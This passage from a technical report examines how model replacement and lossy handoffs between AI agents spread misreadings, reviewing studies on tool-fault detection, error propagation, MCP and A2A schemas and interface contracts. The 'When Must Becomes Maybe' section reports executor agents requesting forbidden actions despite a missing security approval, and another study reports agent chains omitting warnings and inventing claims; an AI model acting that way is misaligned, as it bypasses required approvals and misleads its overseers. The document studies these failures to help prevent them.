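A prompt can also become fitted to one model, though the effect is milder because other models can still read the prompt. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) notes that researchers have called this "Model Drifting". Most measurements of it use automatic tuning, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best on one model.

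Some of the benefit of tuning usually carries over to a new model. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks, then used them with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the original ones, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse.

In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), giving a model a prompt tuned for another model lowered its accuracy by only 1.4% on average, on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. But almost 10% of its answers changed, which could include negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong.

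When a model is replaced, the prompt that helped it most may be the worst one to keep. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared tuned prompts on 559 chess puzzles. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite improved its own model more than any other tuned prompt did, but it made five of the other models worse. A prompt tuned for a model called Jev improved all seven others.

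Model size is also a poor guide to how well a prompt carries over to another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut down the worked examples in prompts for six models and tried each shortened prompt on the other five. Most still worked, but one from a 32-billion-parameter model failed on all five when the models ran without randomness. A prompt from a 9-billion-parameter model carried over better than one from a 72-billion-parameter model.

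*PMPO* (2025) concludes that prompts work best on the model they were tuned for, but its results include an exception. On a task about following directions, a small DeepSeek model scored 77.2% with the prompt tuned for it and 58.4% with one tuned for Qwen2.5-32B. But Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with the Qwen prompt (86.0%) than with its own (80.0%).

Prompts tuned together for a whole team may depend only weakly on one another. Lu and colleagues tuned all of a team's prompts jointly and then installed only some of them. The programming team succeeded 69.8% of the time with two tuned prompts and 69.3% with four. The crafting team did better with three (44.2%) than with all (41.5%). If the prompts had contained private signals like those in Hanabi, installing only some of them should have done more harm.

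When the refund shop changes the assessor's model, it should therefore try the new model with both the tuned prompt and the original, untuned one. It can do this only if it has kept the original.

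## How a misreading travels through a workflow unnoticed

If the refund shop's new reader makes up a delivery date and the assessor approves a claim because of it, the payer receives only the approval and the amount. The payer couldn't question the date even if prompted to, because its input doesn't include one.

The assessor has a better chance of catching the mistake, but would need the customer's letter to tell an invented date from a real one. Even if the shop passes the letter on, the assessor has little reason to check it for a date that the reader has already extracted.

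Most experiments on this problem plant an error in a workflow and trace its effects. They show what a misreading does once it exists, but not how often replacing a component causes one.

### Error messages and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents notice that a tool has gone wrong. The study gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. In most runs, the test software interfered with one tool call. Sometimes the tool reported an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In other runs, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

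A language model then classified each agent's next message by whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its classifications matched a person's in 86% of the 92 cases both classified.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Normal result | 26.8% |

Agents sometimes reported a problem when there was none, so the last row is the baseline. An explicit error raised the reporting rate by 64.5 percentage points over that baseline, while a wrong value raised it by only 32.0. Agents reported the three kinds of explicit error at almost the same rate, although each required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of the result.

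A real misreading could be harder to notice than these planted values. An agent can catch a wrong fuel level if it is higher than the tank can hold, but a fraud score of 0.9 read on a reversed scale doesn't contradict any other information the payer has. On the other hand, agents may have noticed more problems than the results show, because noticing a problem without mentioning it counted as missing it. The models tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind current ones.

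The wrong values had little effect on what the agents did. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a normal run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two normal runs of the same task. Kraishan's explanation is that when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes its report but not its actions. In a workflow, that report is the next agent's input, so a test that checks only the first agent's actions would miss the error.

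Telling two Claude models to check their results after every tool call didn't help. They noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Kraishan points out that a short warning did help in an earlier experiment by other researchers, where models judged one output at a time on request. Noticing a mistake in the middle of a task may be harder. Across all the faults, models with a reasoning phase had a detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than models from the same families without one.

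*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap when it altered tool responses in five agent set-ups. The agents passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the data was faulty. They differed widely on the faulty data, where an agent using a DeepSeek model passed 29 of 40 tests and one using a Llama model passed 13. A company that replaces a model could therefore lose an agent that had been catching other agents' mistakes.

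Neither study replaced a component, although Kraishan's renamed parameter imitates an update. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used real upgrades of Python, Node.js and SQLite, software that runs other programs. It describes changes that raise no error, such as a priority that appeared as "Priority.HIGH" before an upgrade and as "3" afterward. An agent that reads 1 as the most urgent level would put such a case too far down the queue.

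The researchers then built every possible repair from a fixed set of code fragments and tested each one on typical inputs. About 41% of the wrong repairs passed. These were ordinary programs rather than agents, but the result shows how easily a faulty replacement can pass tests on typical inputs.

### How many early errors later agents correct

A later agent can sometimes correct an error it receives. Barrak (2025) measured this in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, using three agents that answered multiple-choice questions on logic, programming and school examinations. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a critic reviewed both answers and gave the final one. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions.

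The planners made 901 errors in 5,384 attempts. Barrak's accuracy figures imply that about 690 final answers were wrong, so the later agents reduced errors by just under a quarter. The reduction was about 40% on the examination and programming questions, and about 10% on the logic questions.

Later agents also introduced errors. For the examination questions, the repair and harm rates that Barrak reports come to 179 wrong answers corrected and 30 right answers changed to wrong ones. These counts match the totals, which fell from 377 planner errors to 228 wrong final answers, a net improvement of 149.

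How much the later agents helped depended on which model went first:

| Planner | Planner's errors | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 403 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet | 308 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 190 | 190 to 199 |

The last entry is a range because Barrak gives two accuracies for one of the combinations. With either figure, the later agents brought no net improvement when Gemini, the strongest model, was the planner. Gemini's remaining errors were probably on the hardest questions, which the other models would also have got wrong. A company that installs a stronger agent early in the workflow can expect fewer errors, but it shouldn't count on the later agents to catch the rest.

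The executor and the critic could both read the original question and work out the answer again, but the refund shop's payer can't, because it never sees the customer's letter. A quarter is therefore probably too optimistic for workflows where the receiver can't see the source.

Some of the combinations Barrak tested differ by only one model, though no agent was replaced in a running workflow. With Gemini as planner and executor, the team answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly when Gemini was also the critic, and 71.7% when GPT-4o was. GPT-4o scored 69.3% alone, so as critic it seems to have answered much as it would have without the others' work.

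These figures come from a version where each agent received only the question and the current answer. With a more structured handoff, changing the critic lowered accuracy by less than one point. So a receiver that replaces correct answers too readily can do as much harm as one that accepts everything, and the form of the handoff affects which happens.

### When a requirement becomes a comment

A handoff can mention all the relevant facts and still lose the instruction that depended on them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to an outside party before a deadline. A reviewer agent correctly finds that a required security approval is missing, so nobody may send the summary yet. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing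 and asks to send the summary anyway.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run, the reviewer had correctly identified a restriction like this one. A model then wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action without seeing the full policy. The permissions stayed the same throughout, so no approval arrived that could have justified going ahead.

In the control runs, the handoff included the full restriction: the instruction to stop, the missing requirement, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. In the other runs, the handoff weakened the restriction, which the researchers defined as turning it into a caveat, postponing it or leaving out an essential part.

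| What the handoff did | Restriction weakened | Executor requested the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened the text over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
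| Shortened the text but kept the schema | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Passed on the restriction unchanged (control) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shortening the text damaged the restriction most often, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. An executor that knows little about a restriction may still choose something safe, but one told in the handoff that somebody can sort out the approval later has a reason to go ahead.

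Most of the content survived in handoffs that kept the schema. The stop instruction disappeared or weakened in 9.7% of them, compared with 86.1% when the text was shortened in several stages. The name of the person who could give approval was lost most often, at 22.2%. None of the 72 executors in this group requested a forbidden action, but an agent that later needed the approval might not know whom to ask.

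To check that the wording was responsible, Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to an executor in two different set-ups. The executors requested the forbidden action 85.2% of the time, but never did so after the researchers restored all four parts of the restriction.

Telling the executor to look for a visible authorisation also worked, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a weakened restriction. Someone who checked only the final action would conclude that the workflow was sound. Any other agent that used the same handoff would still receive the wrong meaning, and it might not have the instruction to look for an authorisation.

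The tasks were artificial, and the researchers chose how the handoffs would change, so these percentages don't show how often agents would make such changes unprompted. In a smaller comparison, however, a procedure they called a normal handoff weakened the restriction in all 48 runs, and 54.2% of those runs led to a forbidden action. The executors were also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop them, so they were following instructions when they acted on a message whose meaning had already changed.

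Sun and colleagues varied the handoffs without replacing any agent. Replacing an agent could have the same effect if the new one summarises differently. Suppose the old assessor wrote "do not pay until the item is back", and the new one writes "approved; return of the item is pending". The new note still mentions the return but leaves out the instruction to wait for it before paying.

### Loss of meaning over several handoffs

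In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed the meaning of a technical report on a product through a chain of three agents. An engineer agent interpreted the report, a designer agent wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and a product manager agent polished the advertisement. Only the engineer saw the report, and the product manager saw only the designer's draft.

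They ran the chain three times for each of five products. GPT-5 then compared each final advertisement with the report and scored the difference from 1 (full agreement with the facts) to 10 (invented claims). The product averages ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score between 4 and 6 means the advertisement left out an important limit, for example by calling a product "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in a pool.

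The researchers counted 61 deviations from the reports:

- 32 omissions;
- 24 exaggerations;
- 3 misrepresentations;
- 2 fabrications.

Omissions are especially hard for a receiver to notice. The product manager could have questioned an extravagant claim, but nothing in the draft indicated that a warning was missing. The agents also seemed unlikely to ask questions. In a separate test, GPT-4o asked about ambiguous requests when it worked alone but never as part of a chain.

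Advertising encourages exaggeration, so a chain that processes refunds would probably drift less. Huang and colleagues scored only the final text, so we can't tell which handoff caused the most drift. We also can't tell how much of it came from having several handoffs, because they didn't compare the chain with a single agent that had the whole report. They kept the same agent roles and prompts throughout, so the drift didn't come from a replacement.

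### Why small error rates add up

A workflow can be fairly unreliable even if each handoff works well. Suppose a workflow has six handoffs, and each keeps the meaning with probability 0.97, whatever happens at the others. The probability that all six keep it is:

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

About 17% of runs would therefore contain at least one misreading. For 99% of runs to contain none, each of the six handoffs would have to preserve the meaning about 99.8% of the time.

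In practice, what happens at one handoff affects the others. Sometimes a later agent puts an error right. Suppose that at each handoff there is a 20% chance of correcting a meaning that is already wrong. If s is the share of runs with the right meaning before a handoff, the share afterwards is:

0.97 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s)

Starting from s = 1 and applying this six times gives about 0.90, so the workflow would end with the right meaning in about 90% of runs instead of 83%.

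An early loss of meaning can also make later misreadings more likely. If one agent shortens a message, the next has less context for interpreting it. Suppose the probability of keeping the meaning falls by one percentage point at each handoff, from 0.97 at the first to 0.92 at the sixth. The meaning would then survive all six handoffs in only 71% of runs.

After a replacement, a high average accuracy can also hide a consistent error. A new reader might misread every claim about an order that arrived in two deliveries but handle all other claims correctly. If those claims make up 3% of the total, the average is 0.97, but every customer who makes one gets the wrong result. Running a claim again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the reader would probably repeat it.

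The effect of an error also depends on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), Yu, Lu and colleagues planted factual errors in six kinds of workflow and ran each one with three Qwen models. When all the agents that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

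How much accuracy fell also depended on how the agents were arranged. When the shared input contained the error, accuracy with the same 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh workflow, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow where agents gave one another a fixed number of rounds of feedback.

The danger of replacing the refund shop's reader therefore depends partly on who uses its output. If the assessor, the payer and a fraud checker all rely on the reader's summary, their agreement is weak evidence that the summary is right.

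Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread by measuring each agent separately. In a simplified version of their method, each agent has a number that describes how strongly an error in its input affects its output. A number below 1 means that the agent reduces the error, and a number above 1 means that it amplifies it. For three agents in a row with the values 0.5, 1.2 and 0.5, the calculation is:

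0.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.3

The final output would contain 30% of the original error. The full method uses a matrix for each agent, because one kind of error can turn into another. It also allows for workflows that branch or contain several rounds.

The method's predictions ranked the test conditions well. Their average correlation with the measured results was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct prediction from the original error. The method was worse at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, only slightly better than the direct prediction's 0.25 to 0.26. A company could use the method to find its more vulnerable arrangements, but not to forecast how many claims would go wrong.

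The method also helped find where a fault began. The researchers disabled one agent's normal function, then tried to identify that agent from the changes in all the agents' outputs. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. Accounting for the changes each agent inherited from upstream raised this to 77%. An engineer who investigates only the agent with the worst output may therefore repair the wrong one.

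Yu and colleagues planted the errors themselves and didn't swap individual agents, so these results also describe misreadings that already exist.

### How these failures are classified

The usual reference for failures of this kind is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed from a close study of 150 records of agents at work (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). Their full collection has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks. MAST divides failures into three broad groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work.

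A misreading that travels unnoticed involves at least two of these. The misunderstanding itself is a misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking lets it reach the final result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had provided real evidence, and the chain gave a confident answer. The paper classifies this as inadequate checking, although one could also ask why the earlier agents' output looked like evidence to the later ones.

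MAST fits some replacements better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), its categories come from systems whose agents shared a workspace and a program that coordinated them. Some categories, such as losing the conversation history, depend on the agents sharing a process, so they apply differently when each agent keeps its own private context, as an assessor from an outside supplier might. Such agents may also act for different organisations, so they can fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover.

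The taxonomy sorts failures by what went wrong during a run, not by what changed beforehand. So it puts a misunderstanding between two agents that have always worked together in the same category as one that began with a recent upgrade. To tell them apart, the refund shop would have to record which version of each component handled each claim.

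## What schemas and agent protocols settle and what they leave open

Some misreadings happen because a message leaves the receiver to guess something. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, but another agent makes the booking.

Suppose the chatbot passes on the request as a sentence that is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot instead has to fill in a form, the fields `departure_airport` and `cabin_class` are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to find out.

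Reid and colleagues call the second version a structured handoff and rank it among the most effective technical controls for a company that runs all its own agents. The form helps, without making either agent more capable, because an ordinary program can detect an empty field, while only a careful reader would notice that a sentence doesn't mention an airport.

### Required fields and invented values

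The example works only if the schema allows a field to be empty. In JSON Schema, the usual language for describing JSON messages, "required" means that a field must appear in the message. The schema specifies separately whether the field may contain `null`, the value for "nothing here".

Suppose the company tries to prevent gaps by allowing only "economy" or "business" as the cabin class. The chatbot then has no valid way to report that it doesn't know. If the company uses structured outputs, a feature many model providers offer that blocks any text that would break the schema, the chatbot would have to pick one of the two. The booking agent would receive a complete, valid form with an invented cabin class.

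Replacing the chatbot can cause the same problem even if the schema allows empty fields. A new chatbot might fill in a likely airport where the old one left the field empty, as the refund shop's new reader did with delivery dates. A format check would accept both messages.

One precaution is to give the agent a valid alternative to guessing. On GitHub's blog, Gwen Davis recommends schemas for an agent's actions as well as its data. In her example, an agent that sorts problem reports must choose one of four actions: assign the report, close it as a duplicate, do nothing, or request more information and list what is missing. The refund shop could similarly add a field beside the delivery date with the values "stated by customer", "inferred" and "unknown". A new reader that infers dates could then mark them as such, although it could still label an inference wrongly.

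### How often a well-formed answer is wrong

An experiment in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* gives some idea of how often an answer has the right form but the wrong content. The researchers, who work at Cisco, gave two models 2,002 general-knowledge questions, many of which had more than one reading, and 330 requests to book flights, some of which left the airline open. They compared three procedures:

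- **Guess.** The model answers at once.
- **Ask freely.** The model decides whether to ask a question in its own words first.
- **Check each field.** The model marks every field as settled, ambiguous or missing, using a schema that lists the possible values. It then sends a formal query about each unsettled field.

A program that knew the intended meaning answered every query. The table gives the accuracy on ambiguous items.

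| Task and model | Guess | Ask freely | Check each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Questions, Gemma 4 | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flights, Gemma 4 | 16% | 75% | 88% |

When Gemma guessed at ambiguous questions, 75% of its answers were wrong. That figure includes malformed responses and timeouts, but they made up only 3% to 7% of its results on the questions. At least two-thirds of its answers must therefore have been well formed but wrong, and a format check would have accepted them. Ambiguous trivia is a hard test, so the rate for refund claims would probably be lower.

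The flight results are weaker evidence about invented values, because a wrong result could contain either an invented airline or an empty field, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Only 57 of the flight requests were ambiguous. Checking each field also raised Sonnet's accuracy on the clear flight requests from 23% to 66%, but it made no difference on clear questions.

### What MCP declares about a tool

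Under the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, a server's definition of each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). It may also include an output schema, a display title, icons and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It has no field for the tool's version.

One of the specification's examples is a weather tool whose output schema requires a temperature, a description of the conditions and the humidity. The schema defines the temperature as a number and gives the unit only in the field's description, "Temperature in celsius". If a replacement server returned a Fahrenheit temperature, such as 72.5, the result would contradict the description but still pass the schema check, which doesn't compare values with descriptions.

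A developer could move some of this meaning into the schema by adding a `unit` field that allows only the value "celsius". A new server that labelled its results "fahrenheit" would then fail the check. One that returned Fahrenheit figures but kept the old label would still pass, so the check works only if the server labels its output correctly.

The MCP specification requires a server that declares an output schema to return results that fit it, but only recommends that clients check them. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Davis describes MCP as "the enforcement layer" that turns schemas into contracts, and writes that agents using it can't invent fields or leave out required inputs. Input validation can prevent those errors, but an agent can still invent the value it puts in a valid field. Davis gives no measurements of how many failures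 the schemas prevent.

A replacement can also go unnoticed for a while. Servers can now set how long a client may reuse a list of tools, and the specification's example is five minutes. If the refund shop's payment company replaced its server within that time, the payer could still be using the old tool descriptions. Servers should send a notification when the list changes, but only subscribed clients receive it.

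Servers should also attach their identity to every result. The Model Context Protocol's Python documentation, *mcp types*, calls this identity "self-reported and unverified" and restricts it to display, logging and debugging. The refund shop could log it to trace which server handled a claim, but shouldn't use it to decide whether to trust a result.

The July version does make it easier for a server to avoid filling in missing values itself. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can answer a call with "input_required" and list what it needs, such as a confirmation or a missing parameter. The client then repeats the call with the answers attached. If the refund shop's payer left out the amount, the payment server could request it instead of applying a default as GitHub's server did with repository visibility. But the server's developer has to decide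 that the amount is worth requesting.

The same announcement introduces a minimum of twelve months between marking a protocol feature as outdated and removing it. This protects companies from sudden changes to MCP itself, but a server's owner can still change what a tool does overnight.

### What A2A declares about an agent

A2A's designers assumed that a client can't see inside the agent it delegates work to. The client gets an agent card, a public file describing the agent, and the state of each task it has delegated. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the client isn't told which tools, memory, model or plan the agent uses. A supplier can therefore replace the model inside its agent without changing anything that A2A requires it to disclose.

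The card lists the agent's skills. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0 of the protocol, each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and may have example requests and a list of media types such as plain text or JSON. Unlike an MCP tool, it has no input or output schema. This leaves a supplier of assessor agents a good deal of freedom:

| What the card or task declares | What a new assessor could change without contradicting it |
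|---|---|
| A skill called "assess refund claims", with a description and examples | How it treats doubtful claims |
| Output in JSON | The names, types and meanings of the fields |
| Agent version 2.1.0 | The model inside, if the supplier doesn't count that as a new version |
| Protocol version 1.0 | Anything that still follows A2A's message rules |
| Task state "completed" | What it must have done before it reports completion |

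The last row matters most to an agent that waits for the result. A2A has nine task states, including "working", "failed" and "input required". "Completed" means the task has finished successfully, but the agent that did the work decides when that is. A payer could report completion before the customer has the money and still comply with the protocol.

A2A is more exact about the state "authorisation required", which an agent uses when it needs a credential or a person's approval. Ghumare notes that agents must not treat this state as permission, or assume that a credential obtained for one interruption covers later messages. A protocol can fix the meaning of a term if its designers consider it important enough.

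Changes to A2A are easier to notice than changes to an agent. Version 1.0, frozen in March 2026, renamed the state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" and changed how messages identify their contents, so programs written for version 0.3 could no longer read the messages. A 0.3 client that contacts an agent supporting only 1.0 receives an error identifying the problem, but there is no comparable error when the meaning of an agent's "completed" changes.

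Extensions can close part of this gap by letting an agent declare a set of extra rules, identified by a web-style address, and refuse requests from clients that don't follow them. Agentic Portal's *Extensions in A2A* gives the example of a "profile" that requires every message to fit a particular schema. Under the versioning rules summarised in Aion's *what are extensions*, an incompatible change needs a new address, and an agent must not silently switch versions.

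Suppliers of refund agents could use this to publish a profile in which a score always means the likelihood of fraud. If a later version reversed the scale, it would need a new address, so a payer that asked for the old version wouldn't receive the new one by accident. The scheme fails if whoever changes the profile doesn't realise the change is incompatible. This is a risk when only the meaning changes, because every old message still fits the schema.

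### Whether anyone checks an agent card

A supplier can sign its card cryptographically. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, a signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the internet domain it names. Ghumare is more cautious, writing that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organization that holds the key. Neither a valid signature nor trust in the organization establishes that the agent does what its card describes.

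Ghumare lists several tools for testing an agent against the A2A protocol. The A2A Inspector displays an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, and another tool tests whether the project's own software libraries work together. These tools would detect a missing field or an illegal change of task state, but an assessor with a reversed score would pass because A2A has no rule about scores.

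A2A also has no standard registry where someone could vet cards before publication. Clients look for a card at a fixed address on the agent's domain, or consult a catalogue that somebody maintains. Ghumare concludes that a language model or the company's own routing table still has to match tasks to agents.

### FIPA-ACL and the first attempt to standardise meaning

Earlier designers wanted the protocol to carry more of the meaning. FIPA-ACL, the 2002 standard, labels each message by its purpose. INFORM is for stating a fact, REQUEST for asking the receiver to do something, and PROPOSE for making an offer. The labels come from speech-act theory, a philosophy of language that treats saying something as an action. Message content is written in a formal language, and the vocabulary field names the ontology (a formal list of concepts and their relations) that defines its terms.

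These labels would have helped the refund shop. An assessor that sends "approved" as an INFORM is reporting that the claim satisfies the policy. To have the refund paid, it would have to send a REQUEST. The payer could tell the two apart without knowing the assessor's prompt.

The ontologies were the weak point. Besides the objection that the vocabulary field was only a label, *Beyond Message Passing* argues that people had to build the ontologies by hand and that the resulting systems were too rigid for open-ended work. Related projects to describe web services formally also struggled, because their ontologies were hard to maintain and did not work well with ordinary web software. A company replacing an agent would have had to find a replacement that used the same ontology or translate between two ontologies.

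Some of FIPA-ACL survives in A2A. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* points out that A2A's task requests, results and status updates correspond to different speech acts. The paper also proposes a successor to the vocabulary field. Before exchanging work, two agents would compare the vocabularies they support and agree on one by name and version, such as version 2.1 of a travel vocabulary. If a replacement agent supported only version 3, they would fail to agree and the workflow would stop, which is better than a misreading. The researchers tested only the queries about unclear fields, not this negotiation.

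### The dispute over who should settle meaning

*Beyond Message Passing*, an April 2026 survey, divides communication into three layers: delivering a message, structuring it, and ensuring that both sides understand it the same way. It scores 18 protocols on nine features and finds that most do well on the first two layers but poorly on the third. Developers then have to handle meaning in prompts and in custom software around each agent. Replacing an agent can easily break this arrangement because the new supplier never sees those prompts.

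The scores come from reading specifications, and some are debatable. MCP gets no credit for clarification, although its servers had been able to ask users for input since June 2025. A2A gets full credit for it, although according to the survey's text, neither protocol specifies how agents should negotiate an ambiguous meaning.

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about group decisions. Kang and Diponegoro checked five protocols, including MCP and A2A, against six requirements, such as voting, recording dissent and referring a decision to a person. Of the 30 combinations, they rated six as partly supported and none as fully supported. MCP and A2A can carry a vote of −0.6 from one agent to another, but neither protocol defines a negative number as opposition. They deliberately ignored what developers could build on top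 of the protocols. They acknowledge that an A2A extension could in theory supply the missing rules, but found that nobody had written one.

The opposing view is that language models have made formal definitions largely unnecessary. A current model can read "Temperature in celsius" and act on it, whereas a program from 2002 couldn't use a term missing from its ontology. The designs of MCP and A2A both reflect this view. In MCP, the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, and in A2A, agents' skills are described in plain language for the person or program choosing an agent.

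Several results support it. In the Cisco experiment, letting Sonnet ask a question in its own words raised its accuracy on ambiguous flights from 0% to 67%, while the formal procedure raised it to 72%. Accuracy with the formal procedure was still 72% when Sonnet wasn't shown the list of airlines, so it didn't need a vocabulary to detect that a request failed to mention an airline. In the Hanabi tests, a plain description of the human conventions also helped, as long as the partner followed them.

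The results on general-knowledge questions suggest the opposite. When Sonnet was free to ask, it made an average of 1.10 calls per ambiguous question. Asking takes at least one extra call, so it asked about at most one question in ten. In the rest, it apparently saw only one reading and answered that one. In a second test on a smaller sample, it got 51% of the ambiguous questions right when it had the list of possible readings. Without the list it got 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, even though it made a second call every time. Asking doesn't help much if the model doesn't know what it might have misunderstood.

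After a replacement, misreadings are more likely to resemble the ambiguous questions than the missing airline. When a payer receives "approved" or a score of 0.9, no field is empty and the value has a plausible reading, so the payer has no reason to look for another. In the experiment, human annotators had already listed the possible readings of each question. Companies rarely have such a list for their own messages, but when the shop replaces an agent, it can make one by comparing what the old and new agents mean by the same message.

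The experiment is limited evidence in the dispute because the researchers were testing their own proposal, ran each condition once and used a responder that always gave the right answer. A real upstream agent might misunderstand the query or invent a reply.

Better models also can't recover a meaning that nobody wrote down. If a field is called `score` and its description is "claim score between 0 and 1", even the most capable model can only guess which end of the scale means fraud. Even when a description exists, the result depends on how the model reads it. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, rewriting a tool's description alone lowered agents' scores.

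The critics are therefore right that current protocols leave much of the meaning to the agents, but the evidence doesn't show that a company needs a full ontology. A plain one-sentence definition is probably enough for most fields. The refund shop should focus on the few terms that two competent agents could read differently, such as "approved", "completed" and the direction of the score. It should also reread those definitions when it replaces the receiving agent, since a new model may interpret the same sentence differently.

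## Contracts and checks at each handoff

A company can define its ambiguous terms in an interface contract for each handoff. Ordinary code can check some clauses, but others need a person, or a second language model that compares the message with its source.

### A contract for the reader and the assessor

The refund shop might write this contract for the handoff from its reader to its assessor:

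| Clause | Requirement | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | The number the shop gave the customer's letter on arrival. A second message with the same number replaces the first and doesn't open a new claim. | Code |
| Order number | Eight digits that match an order in the shop's records. | Code |
| Amount | The sum the customer wants back, in pounds and pence, including delivery costs. It is above zero and no higher than the order total. | Code for the range, a second model for the customer's meaning |
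| Delivery date | The day the goods reached the customer, as year, month and day. It falls between the date of the order and the date of the letter. | Code for the range, a second model for the customer's meaning |
| Fault | "Damaged", "not working", "wrong item" or "other". | Code for the list, a second model for the choice |
| Omitted fields | An empty field has the status "not stated" or "unreadable". It never means zero or "no". | Code for the status, a second model for whether the letter really lacks the information |
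| Doubt | A filled field has the status "stated" or "inferred". A stated value comes with the customer's exact words. | Code for whether the words are in the letter, a second model for whether they support the value |
| Restrictions | If anything in the letter rules out payment for now, the message gives the instruction to wait, what is missing, who can resolve it and what the assessor may do meanwhile. | Code for the four parts, a second model or a person for restrictions the reader missed |
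| Completion | The reader has opened the letter and every attachment, and every field has a status. | Code, using the harness's log |
| Error rate | Unflagged errors occur in no more than 2% of claims. | A person, on a sample of claims |
| Breach | The message doesn't reach the assessor. The reader gets one chance to correct it, then the claim goes to staff. Nobody fills in a default. | Code |

The contract also requires the assessor to decide claims only on stated values. If a value is inferred or not stated, the assessor asks the customer. If a field is unreadable, the assessor passes the claim to staff.

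If a new reader works out a delivery date from the order but marks it "stated", it has to quote the letter, and the code rejects the message if the quoted words aren't there. The reader could still quote real words that don't support the date, such as "it arrived broken", and only a second model or a person could catch that.

The quotation rule follows *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, a model listed a user's requirements, each with an exact quotation from the request and a condition that code could test. Software then discarded any item whose quotation wasn't in the request.

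The contract separates "not stated" from "unreadable" because a program can easily treat both as zero. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) gives the example of a program that divides a 600 kW power demand between two data centres. One has 400 kW to spare, and the record for the other is missing. A common line of code turns the missing record into zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kW that may not exist. Under Song's contract, the program must report insufficient evidence and name the site with no record.

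For example, a restriction might arise when a customer mentions that the bank is already returning the money. In its message, the reader would tell the assessor not to approve payment, ask for confirmation from the bank, name the payments team as the contact, and allow the assessor to keep the claim open. Sun and colleagues restored these four parts to damaged handoffs. The receiving agents recognised the obstacle in 6.2% of cases with the damaged versions and 99.2% with the restored ones.

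### Three levels of assurance

Writing a clause down doesn't make a model obey it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, distinguish three levels of assurance:

- **Prompt-only.** The program asks the model to follow the rule and never checks.
- **Code-checked.** The program tests the result, and rejects or repairs anything that breaks the rule.
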